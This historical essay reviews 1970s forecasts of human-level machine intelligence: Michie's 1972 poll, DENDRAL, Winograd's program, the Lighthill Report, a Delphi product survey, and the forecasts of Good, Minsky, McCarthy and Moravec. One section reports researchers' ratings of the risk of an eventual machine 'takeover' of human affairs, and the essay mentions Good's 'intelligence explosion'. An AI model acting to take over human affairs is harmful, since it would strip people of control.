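# Thirty-year forecasts of machine knowledge made in the 1970s: what was predicted, what happened, and when straight-line extrapolation misleads

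## What did machines know in the early 1970s?

In the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, predicted when their field would reach certain goals. Some looked about thirty years ahead, to around 2000, and described machines that would know about as much as a person and think as well as people or better. Those thirty years have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened.

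The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and its target date, so a forecast made in 1973 about 2003 has a horizon of thirty years. Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to match an adult human across intellectual tasks, though forecasters have worded the idea in many ways. Machine knowledge is the information about the world that a system can use correctly, whether people wrote it in or the system learned it. Straight-line extrapolation assumes that a quantity will keep growing by the same amount each year. In exponential growth, the quantity rises by the same percentage each year, so the yearly increase keeps getting bigger. Growth along an S-curve speeds up at first and then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling.

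Donald Michie, of the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, reviewed AI in *Nature* when the field was about twenty-five years old. His article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), also includes a poll of researchers on when machines would reach adult human level. Each program he described contained a little knowledge about one subject. One solved school algebra problems written in English, another took questions from NASA scientists about Moon rocks, and a third had learned to play checkers as well as a good county player.

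Michie compared two journeys to show how narrow this knowledge was. The computer aboard the Apollo spacecraft had to get it to the Moon and back, but the computer's world was simple enough for a set of equations to describe completely. A machine sent to the tobacconist and back would have a harder job, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, it might be raining, and something unexpected could happen anywhere along the way.

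### Knowledge written in by hand

One program, DENDRAL, did contain extensive knowledge of its subject. Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others built it at Stanford University. It was an early knowledge-based system, a program that relies on facts and rules people entered by hand. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe it in *DENDRAL* as one of the first large programs to rely on detailed knowledge of a particular task.

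The task was to work out the structure of an unknown compound, which analytical chemists do every day. A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample to break its molecules into fragments, then records how much there is of each weight of fragment. The chemist uses these measurements to work out the whole molecule's structure. Knowing how many atoms of each element the molecule contains is not enough, because the same atoms can join in different ways, and each arrangement, called an isomer, is a different substance.

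*On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) lists the number of possible structures for a family of molecules that contain a single oxygen atom, including the simple alcohols and ethers. Four carbon atoms allow 7 structures, five allow 14, six allow 32, ten allow 989 and twenty allow 11,428,365. The count at least doubles with each added carbon atom. A straight line through the first two figures, which adds 7 structures per atom, gives only 49 at ten carbon atoms, too low by a factor of twenty.

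AI researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and Michie called it their "natural enemy". As a problem gains parts, the number of ways to combine them multiplies until no computer can try them all. Faster hardware helps little. A computer that runs twice as fast can try twice as many structures in the same time, but for all but the smallest of these molecules, adding one carbon atom more than doubles the number of structures.

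Stored knowledge was the remedy, because a single fact about a subject can rule out millions of candidates before a program examines any of them. Michie's purest example is a puzzle by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Two opposite corner squares are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. A program that tries out placements will have far too many to check. But a solver who knows that every domino covers one white square and one black can see at once that the task is impossible, because the two missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

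DENDRAL's designers came to the same remedy after their general design failed on larger molecules. In that design, a generator could list every possible structure for a formula, and a predictor worked out the spectrum each structure should give, for comparison with the real one. With larger molecules, the generator produced too many candidates, and each test took too much computing time. So the group added a planner, a set of rules for reading the spectrum before the search began, and let the generator build only what the rules allowed.

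The rule for ketones is an example of this knowledge. A ketone has a carbon atom bonded to an oxygen atom in the middle of its chain. This pair weighs 28 units, and the molecule tends to break on one side of it or the other. The fragment that keeps the pair can therefore have either of two weights, which add up to the weight of the whole molecule plus 28 because both include the pair. The planner looked for two peaks with that sum, and for high peaks 28 units below each. Butanone, a small ketone, weighs 72, and its two fragments weigh 43 and 57, which add up to 100.

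Michie reprinted some of the group's results in a table. One row concerns di-n-decyl ether, an oxygen atom between two straight chains of ten carbon atoms each:

| Stage | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 11,428,365 |
| After applying the rules to the mass spectrum | 22,366 |
| After adding the number of methyl groups | 1 |

A methyl group is a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms, and it forms the end of a chain. A second instrument, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, shows how many methyl groups a molecule has.

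The figure of 22,366 is the number of structures that remain if the rules have fixed the middle of the molecule, an oxygen atom with a carbon atom on either side, and left nine carbon atoms to arrange on each flank. Nine carbon atoms can form 211 different groups, which make 211 × 212 / 2 = 22,366 possible pairs. If the molecule has only two methyl groups, there is one at the end of each chain and there are no branches, so only one arrangement fits.

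Michie's caption is not quite right to credit the cut to a stored theory of "chemical stability". According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, the general rules about stability exclude nothing when a molecule has only one atom that is not carbon or hydrogen, as this ether does. The specialised rules for reading spectra produced the whole cut. For one family of compounds, the amines, the group estimated that the specialised methods ran up to thirty thousand times faster than the most general ones.

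The designers drew such rules out of chemists slowly and painstakingly, one family of compounds at a time. Michie reported that the resulting program outperformed post-doctoral chemists on certain families, but its designers rated it "a novice, or worse" on the rest, which made up most of chemistry. A machine that could learn the rules from examples would have avoided this work, but Michie named that ability, inductive generalisation, as the part of intelligence that researchers still understood least.

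### What the word "they" requires

A chemist can list what a program needs to know about ketones, but nobody could do the same for everyday English. Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed why with two sentences that both begin, as Michie quoted them, "The city councilmen refused to give the women a permit for a demonstration". One ends "because they feared violence", and the other "because they advocated revolution". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, although the grammar is the same.

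Readers take "they" to be the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, usually without noticing that there was a choice. The two sentences have the same grammar, both nouns are plural, and nothing in a dictionary rules out either group fearing or advocating something, so readers have to rely on what they know about how a city works. For the first sentence, they need to know that councils are responsible for public order, that crowds sometimes turn violent, and that an official who expects violence has a reason to say no. For the second, they need to know that people demonstrate to press for political change, and that a revolution would probably remove the council, so its members are unlikely to call for one. Each of these facts depends on others about law, office and protest, and Michie concluded that the choice draws on knowledge from "almost every corner of social and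 political life".

The difficulty affected translation because French uses one word for "they" when it refers to men and another when it refers to women. A translating machine therefore has to decide who feared violence before it can finish the sentence. Michie thought Winograd's work had left no doubt that only knowledge-based systems could solve machine translation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern later made sentences of this type into a test for machines in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Winograd's own program could not handle such sentences, a limit he had chosen when he designed it.

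In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) wrote that it was folly, for the time being, to think of giving a program everything that a person knows when entering a conversation. His program instead dealt with "a tiny bit of the world", a simulated table with toy blocks, pyramids and a box, and an arm to move them. Given a typed order to pick up a big red block, it first found a place for the green block on top. When an order did not make clear which pyramid the person meant, it printed a message that it could not tell. After Winograd typed in that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program built one when told to. A reply took 10 to 15 seconds on average.

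The program could do all this because "it" and "they" could refer to only a handful of objects on the table-top, and Winograd could write down everything that mattered about them. The program had a rule that only animate things can pick something up, so it could work out that a table cannot, but it had no rules about councils.

### Overdue forecasts and a critical report

By 1973 AI researchers had also made some embarrassing forecasts. In a 1957 lecture quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs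 or of qualitative statements. Whether the music prediction came true is debatable, but the chess prediction had failed by 1967. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, put the best chess programs of 1972 at the level of an experienced amateur in an English county club, and chess masters beat them easily. A computer did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997.

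Marvin Minsky of MIT allowed more time, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast came due between 1992 and 1997, so nobody could have called it wrong in 1973. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts of this and many other early predictions. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but he also found that later writers commonly exaggerate how much some of the best-known forecasts claimed.

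James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, wrote the main survey in the report that bears his name. He finished it in July 1972 after two months of reading and correspondence, and the same publication included replies from the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, Michie and others. Lighthill wrote that discoveries in no part of AI had produced the major impact researchers had once promised. He singled out their failure to account for the combinatorial explosion as the general cause. He praised DENDRAL, which he thought succeeded because it stored as much detail as possible about one subject. He also admired Winograd's program, but he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods from the table-top to a much wider world.

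Lighthill and Michie had much the same evidence, and both saw that programs succeeded when people had given them extensive knowledge of a subject. Michie saw this as a way forward and thought that complete, if very primitive, working models of an intelligent system were not far off. Lighthill saw it as a limitation, because if the intelligence in a program came from the people who supplied its knowledge, success in chemistry brought a general-purpose machine no nearer. He judged that goal "as remote as ever".

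The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. The outlook was less gloomy elsewhere. Muehlhauser points out that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, counts about 1975 to 1985 as boom times.

Bold predictions continued despite the disappointments. In 1972, scientists whom Lighthill called able and respected wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale knowledge base, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised his readers to compare such claims with how earlier predictions had turned out. He sympathized with those who thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a general system that could handle a large body of knowledge by learning. He declined to speculate about anything later.

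## What did surveys of AI researchers in the 1970s predict?

The scientists who wrote to Lighthill that machines might outdo people by 2000 gave only their own views. Two group forecasts from the same period give a better idea of how many researchers agreed. In a poll that Michie published in a 1973 article, computer scientists estimated how long a machine would take to reach adult human level. The same year, a team in California presented a Delphi study, a survey in rounds, in which experts estimated when hypothetical products, such as a typewriter that takes dictation, would appear.

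### The 1972 poll

Michie described the 67 people in the poll as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". They estimated how many years it would take to develop a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". They also estimated when there would be a significant industrial spin-off, when machine intelligence would contribute to the study of the brain, and when the study of the brain would contribute to machine intelligence. Michie does not specify in the article which tasks a machine would have to perform to reach adult human level.

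Michie plotted the answers as curves. Muehlhauser took the percentages for adult human level from a clearer table in a 1973 paper. These percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Expected wait from 1972 | Calendar years | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

About a quarter of the researchers expected human-level machine intelligence by 1992, roughly when Minsky's "generation" would end, and they were wrong. The largest group expected it to take more than fifty years.

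*Michie and overoptimism*, a blog post by the research group AI Impacts, reports 63 respondents to the poll, so four of the 67 presumably skipped this question. That works out to about 17 people who chose twenty years or less, 20 who chose twenty to fifty, and 26 who chose longer. The median choice was fifty years, or 2022.

### What an answer of "fifty years" could mean

The respondents seem to have picked from a few fixed answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so it is hard to tell what they expected after 30. A researcher in 1972 who thought the machine would arrive in 2002 would have chosen 50 years if she took each answer as a deadline. If she took each answer as a rough date, she would have chosen 20, because 30 is closer to 20 than to 50.

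Later accounts of the survey conflict. Muehlhauser treats the answers as deadlines, reading "20" as twenty years or less. A summary in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which cannot be right if 27% expected to wait twenty years or less. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "20" meant about twenty years and few people chose anything shorter.

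If the answers are read as deadlines, the share who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2002 could be anywhere from 27% to 59%. If the dates expected by those who chose fifty years were spread evenly between 1992 and 2022, a third of that group would have expected it before 2002. The total for 2002 would then be about 38%, and the median date would be around 2014 instead of 2022. For a majority to have expected it by 2002, more than seven in ten of those who chose fifty years must have had a date between 1992 and 2002 in mind.

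If the dates were rough, the answer "20" would cover waits of up to about 35 years, and no more than 27% of the researchers could have expected the machine by 2002. So those who expected it within thirty years were probably a minority, though perhaps a large one.

The answer "more than fifty" years is also vague. It could have come from someone who expected the machine in sixty years or someone who thought it would never exist, and Muehlhauser's percentages do not separate the two. He also points out that the respondents do not seem to have given confidence levels. Two people with the same opinion about progress could therefore have given different dates, if one named the year by which the machine was as likely as not to exist and the other named the later year by which it was almost certain.

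### Who took part

Michie did not explain how the 67 respondents came to take part or how many others declined. AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran the poll himself. His article was based on lectures at University College London in November 1972, so the respondents may have been his audience.

The source of the sample matters because people who work on a technology, or choose to attend lectures about it, may be more hopeful about it than their colleagues. But people "close to" the field could also include sceptics from neighbouring subjects. Even if the sample were random, 63 answers would give each percentage a 95% margin of error of about eleven or twelve points either way. The difference between the 32% and the 42% is therefore too small to conclude much from.

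Despite these faults, the survey is the best available record of what the field as a whole expected. Muehlhauser found no earlier survey of experts on human-level machines, and no later one until 2005. For opinion during the boom of the early 1980s and the disappointment afterwards, researchers have to rely on what individuals happened to publish.

AI Impacts compared the poll with the MIRI dataset, a collection of published predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found only eleven individual forecasts from before 1980. A twelfth entry, a survey attributed to Firschein and Coles, was an accidental duplicate of the Michie poll, which the two men had mentioned in one of their papers.

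AI Impacts used these numbers to answer the common charge that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. If the 63 respondents disagreed with the other forecasters on record, then those other forecasters were the exception. That is fair as a head count, but the 63 came from a single sample, and how they were chosen is unexplained. They may have shared teachers or employers, or sat in the same lecture hall, so their answers are weaker evidence than 63 independent forecasts.

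### The risk of a takeover

Most of Michie's respondents thought that success in building intelligent machines would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who replied called the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

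About half of those who replied thought the risk was real, at a time when the best programs could play checkers and rearrange simulated blocks. Michie did not say how many people replied. The word "ultimate" also set no date, so a researcher who thought human-level machines were a century away could still call the risk substantial. Nor did Michie report whether the people who expected such machines soon were more worried than the rest.

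He described a more ordinary danger that a working party had discussed in June 1972 at a Rockefeller Foundation meeting on Lake Como. Its members expected cities to connect the computers that ran telephones, electricity, traffic, banks and hospitals, and later to let these systems plan and make decisions. City dwellers could then depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. The suggested remedies included auditing computer programs and research on programs that could analyse other programs. The members also hoped that automated factories would bring back one-off goods, and that hobbyists might one day publish their own writing.

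### No objective basis

Michie wrote that an objective basis for such predictions would be desirable but "is lacking at present". He could only record samples of subjective opinion and suggest questions for later research, and he did not claim that the poll measured the rate of progress.

He did have a way to judge how far the field had come. He listed seven abilities for a working model of an intelligent system:

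- forming an internal picture of its surroundings
- using the picture to plan actions
- looking for the information it needs while it carries out a plan
- recovering when a plan goes wrong
- coping with complex and untidy surroundings
- accepting new goals and working out its own approach to them
- learning general lessons from past successes and failures

Of the seven, the Apollo computer scored a significant mark only for the third. By 1973, each of the seven existed in some experimental program, so he was optimistic about a primitive working model. He left "a topic for separate consideration" the question of how long it would take to raise such a model to near-human performance. Poll respondents had estimated that time, along with the time to build the first model, and he had no evidence to check their answers against.

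### Experts put dates on imaginary products

Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the Lockheed Research Laboratory worked with Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute on a more elaborate forecast. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which they presented at an AI conference, described machines as still far from an intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. A year later they reported the results to engineers in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, under the title *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974).

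The surveys used the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute had invented for long-term forecasting. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, so they can express unusual opinions without embarrassment. The organisers combine the answers and, unlike in an ordinary poll, send the group's response back to each expert, who can then revise an earlier view or add to it.

Forty-one AI experts, including members of the International Joint Artificial Intelligence Council, took part in three rounds of the survey. The organisers had first tested the questionnaire on colleagues and specialists in the Delphi method, and revised the questions and the list of products as a result. For each product, the experts estimated when a prototype and then a commercial version would appear, and judged how likely and how desirable its uses and effects would be.

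The organisers gave an initial list of 21 products to a separate workshop of engineers in the San Francisco area. The engineers played consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., which had spent heavily on hiring some of the best people in the field and now had to choose what to make. They judged which products were feasible, what might go wrong, how to sell them and how they would affect society.

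The magazine article gives expected prototype dates for nine products, with a description of what existed in 1974:

| Product | What it would do | What existed in 1974 | Prototype expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification system | Recognise people by voice, fingerprint or face | Systems that could tell apart 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices | Late 1970s |
| Universal game player | Learn a new game as a person would, and play at any level from novice to master | A separate program for each game | By 1980 |
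| Voice-response order taker | Answer spoken questions about goods and make up orders | Systems good enough for a catalogue of about 500 items | About 1980 |
| Automatic diagnostician | Diagnose illness from tests and a patient's answers | Programs written from scratch for each medical use | About 1980 |
| Industrial robot | Inspect and assemble products by sight and touch | Robots that repeated fixed movements, as in spot welding | About 1980 |
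| Robot tutor | Teach almost as well as a human teacher | Programs that answered students' unexpected questions on one subject | Early 1980s |
| Automated intelligence system | Monitor incoming information, connect facts and draw conclusions | Programs that needed people to select and encode their data | Early 1980s |
| Talking typewriter | Type normal speech as accurately as a human typist | Reliable phonetic transcription of 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s |
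| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Replace hearts, livers, lungs and other organs | Experimental heart pacemakers with feedback control | Mid-1980s |

Nearly all of these dates were between five and fifteen years away. The workshop engineers agreed that all nine products were feasible and likely to be available within fifteen years. They thought the same of four others: an automated inquiry system, a computer model of a patient's body, a weather analysis system, and a machine that used an animal's eyes and brain. The magazine article does not name the remaining eight products on the list.

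None of these thirteen products had a thirty-year horizon, so the forecasts imply little about 2000 except that machines of this kind should have been familiar by then. The article gives only one approximate date for each product, so readers cannot tell how far the experts agreed. The dates are also for prototypes, which a laboratory can demonstrate long before anyone can buy the product.

A machine can also be useful without broad knowledge. An order-taking machine only needs the contents of a catalogue, and a factory robot only has to recognise the parts on its assembly line. So people could have expected most of the nine products by the mid-1980s and still put adult human level beyond 2022.

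### Unsolved problems behind the dates

Several of the products needed much more knowledge than an order taker did. Firschein and colleagues explained this in a part of the article about unsolved fundamental problems. People do not pause between words, so a listener has to know the language to work out where each word ends, often from the meaning of the sentence. A typewriter that transcribed ordinary speech would therefore need some of the knowledge that readers use to understand Winograd's sentences about the councilmen.

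The paper has a similar example about a car that runs over a toy, in which "it" refers in turn to the accident, the toy and a driveway that "had to be repaved". According to the paper, programs had so far managed only small vocabularies in specialised settings.

Simply adding facts to a program did not solve the problem. Theorem-proving programs could deduce new facts from old ones, but they took longer to prove anything as their store of facts grew, because they could not ignore the irrelevant ones. This was a serious obstacle for the automated intelligence system, which was meant to draw conclusions from a constant stream of information. Such programs also handled contradictions badly. A person who knows that a whale is a mammal can still treat it as a fish when that is convenient, but the programs could not do this.

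The universal game player would also have to find the best description of a problem for itself, which nobody knew how to program. People often solve a hard problem by finding a better way to describe it, as with the colours of the squares in McCarthy's domino puzzle. Programmers could supply a good description of one particular problem. In 1974, people had to work out by careful introspection what information each game program needed about its game. A machine that could learn any new game from a human teacher would have to do that work itself.

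The authors expected prototypes of the game player within about six years and of the talking typewriter within about eleven, but they did not explain how researchers would overcome these problems in that time. They did say that the robot tutor's success was "very dependent" on progress in language understanding and in the psychology of knowledge and learning. An expert who expects that progress soon will give an early date for the tutor, so the date is partly a forecast about basic research.

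The authors also asked critics of AI for their opinions. One compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of going to the moon. The paper did not answer this objection directly, though going from a 100-word typewriter to one for normal speech was just the sort of step the critic had in mind.

### Effects on people

The experts were fairly restrained about the effects of the products. They thought it very possible that talking typewriters would displace secretaries or change their work considerably. They were more doubtful that game-playing machines would draw people away from television, or that artificial organs would greatly lengthen human life. Some feared that governments would use automatic identification to monitor people.

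Like Michie's working party, the authors wanted someone to check such machines. Some mobile laboratory robots were already fast and strong enough to injure people, and the authors asked whether designers should be free to release them into streets and homes without review. They suggested a board, similar to those for medical safety and ethics, that could set standards and recommend laws.

### The authors' doubts

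Firschein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. The three rounds took each expert about five hours, and most had little time. Some disagreed with part or all of the Delphi approach but did not think it worth the effort to revise the questionnaire, so they answered half-heartedly. This weakens the main advantage of a Delphi study, because an expert who does not reconsider after seeing the group's answers contributes no more than in an ordinary poll.

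The experts also rated their own expertise, and these ratings bunched around "moderately expert". The authors suspected that true experts were modest about their knowledge and that novices exaggerated theirs. If each answer were weighted by a self-rating from 1 to 5, an expert who deserved a 5 and a novice who deserved a 1 might both put down 3. Their answers would then count equally, although the expert's should count five times as much. The authors tried to correct the ratings with a technique from Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future, but they did not think there was a valid way to solve the problem.

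They also had a worry about forecasting in general, which was that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate longer-term prospects, an idea now known as Amara's law. They did not mention adjusting the product dates for this. If respondents to both surveys had this tendency, the nine prototypes would take longer than the experts expected, and some of the people who put human-level machines beyond 2022 were too pessimistic.

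## What did individual researchers expect, and did they assume slow, steady progress?

Respondents to the two surveys gave dates without reasons. Only a few researchers published forecasts under their own names and explained their reasoning, which shows more clearly what pace of progress they expected. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move towards human-level machines. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss such machines even as a medium-term possibility.

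### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Michie at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, repeatedly predicted when an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built. He defined it in 1965 as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is a higher standard than matching an ordinary adult. In 1970 he expected it "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004.

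Muehlhauser tracked down his earlier guesses too:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", then an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before the end of the century |
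| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Between 1962 and 1970, eight years passed and the expected date moved back by sixteen. The wait had grown from sixteen years to twenty-four.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, used the history of computers and programs to predict their future. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. He did not expect the last steps to resemble the early ones, although a list of generations suggests regular progress. In 1965, he had argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. This would produce an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

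He did not expect an even pace before that point either. In 1962 he had written that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that anyone who managed this could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. If most of the difficulty lies in reaching the lizard's level, researchers could work for decades with little to show for it and still be nearly finished.

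### The forecast that Minsky denied

In 1970, Brad Darrach reported the year's most famous forecast in *Life* magazine, attributing it to Minsky, who may never have made it. Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Darrach added that other AI researchers thought this timetable somewhat wishful and commonly estimated fifteen years.

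Muehlhauser compared several histories of the field and found good reasons to doubt the article. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

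These errors make Darrach an unreliable source, but they do not prove that he invented this quotation. Minsky had an obvious motive to disown it once the forecast period had passed. The 1970 denial is stronger evidence because nobody yet knew that the forecast would fail. Minsky's own 1967 book allowed a "generation", which is several times longer than three to eight years, and it is more reliable evidence of what he believed.

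### Waiting for a breakthrough

McCarthy, who set the domino puzzle, refused to name a year. In a 1977 article he said that future work would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reported the same range for domestic robots. Muehlhauser found no printed source for the line before 1977, but McCarthy was already using the range at the end of 1972.

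Counted from 1977, McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477, so almost nothing that happens could prove it wrong. But it reflects a definite view of how progress works. A Manhattan Project can speed up building something once people know what to build, and McCarthy thought they did not. If a discovery has to come first, nobody can calculate its date from how fast computers are improving or how many programs researchers have written.

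McCarthy was just as reluctant when Michie's working party met on Lake Como in June 1972 to discuss the social effects of intelligent machines. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from its unpublished papers. McCarthy declared it "too early to speculate". Michie nevertheless handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, with a scale from five to fifty years for when machines would come near adult human intelligence. He later gave the same questionnaire to the 67 computer scientists in his poll.

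Powell thinks it was disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too early. The participants readily listed risks, including cut-throat international competition and aids for "political megalomaniacs", and they had funding to protect. McCarthy's planned speech also assumed that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies. But someone can believe both that AI would give good advice and that nobody knows when it will exist. Powell's criticism is stronger against the group's decision to put off acting on the risks than against McCarthy's refusal to give a date.

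Calvin Gotlieb and Allan Borodin of the University of Toronto were gloomier. In their 1973 textbook *Social Issues in Computing*, they wrote that, apart from well-defined mathematical computation, the best programs were far inferior to people at any task that required intelligence, judgment and comprehensive knowledge. For many such tasks they saw "little or no prospect of achieving human performance within the foreseeable future" (quoted in DiMarco, *Fifty years of Social Issues in Computing, and the Impact of AI*, 2023).

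They reasoned that computers and people seemed to work in very different ways, and that faster computers would not change this. They hedged by writing "many tasks" rather than all tasks, and "the foreseeable future" rather than a fixed period. They also declined to set any limit on what people could do with computers as tools, even in the short term.

Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) includes speculations about the future of AI. He guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Like McCarthy, he predicted what would have to come first but gave no timetable.

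### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, thought he could calculate a date. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he blamed AI's disappointing progress largely on computers that were about a million times too weak.

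Moravec reached this figure by comparing human vision with the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, so he treated each picture as a million dots. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one simple operation, such as filtering a picture to bring out detail. The eye can deal with about ten pictures a second, which implies 10,000 operations on whole pictures every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this to about 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

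He also made an estimate for the whole brain. He assumed that it has 40 billion nerve cells and that each can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion changes a second. By a similar measure, the PDP-10 could make at most 27 million, so the gap was again a factor of about a million.

Moravec based his date of 1986 on falling prices. The price of an electronic component, adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years. In 1976, a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so $1 million bought about a thousand of them, and Moravec needed a million. He expected a mass market for microprocessors to cut the cost of computing a hundredfold in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold cut in the five years after that. By 1986, computing would therefore cost a thousandth as much as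 in 1976, and $1 million would buy the million machines he needed.

This is exponential growth, and a straight-line forecast from the same prices would be far lower. At the usual rate, $1 million would have bought 100 of the small computers in 1971 and 1,000 in 1976, a gain of 900. Adding another 900 every five years gives 2,800 by 1986, and it would take more than five thousand years to reach a million. The exponential forecast hardly depends on the special boost from microprocessors, since tenfold price cuts every five years would have reached a million machines by 1991 without it.

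Moravec argued that with this much computing power the rest would follow, as it had for flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but people struggled until their engines were powerful enough, and they refined their aeroplanes after the first crude ones had flown. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), a popular version he revised in 1978, he expected a way of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

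### Would more power have been enough?

Moravec dated his essay 12 May 1976. By 29 May, McCarthy's computer files contained an unsigned reply, evidently his own, titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought the computers of the time could reach it if someone programmed them well enough.

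McCarthy called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed "simply false". His sharpest objection used Moravec's own numbers. If human vision applies a thousand operations to a picture and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds for each operation, the computer should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 model should need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If computing power were all that was missing, he should have been able to show a program that understood a picture as a person does, only very slowly.

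Moravec's popular essay gives a reason to think that slow computers hold back the discovery of good methods as well as their use. He had to test a change to his driving program on tens of pictures before he could tell whether it helped, and that took hours. Some promising ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so he could not reasonably spend the days or weeks needed to test them. McCarthy granted something similar when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

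The two men therefore disagreed less about the value of fast computers than about whether ideas would arrive on the same schedule as the hardware. Moravec's method estimates when the hardware will be available. That date also applies to human-level machine intelligence only if the necessary programs are written at about the same time, and a chart of hardware prices is not evidence that they will be.

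### What people remembered later

Recollections are weaker evidence than documents from the time, because people know how things turned out, but Moravec's can be compared with his essays. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled first writing up his argument in 1974, when he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could succeed in about ten years for "a few billion dollars". In his 1976 essay, he also gave ten years but put the price at $1 million. The figures are closer than they look, because the lower price applied to 1986, and a million small computers at $1,000 each would have cost $1 billion in 1976.

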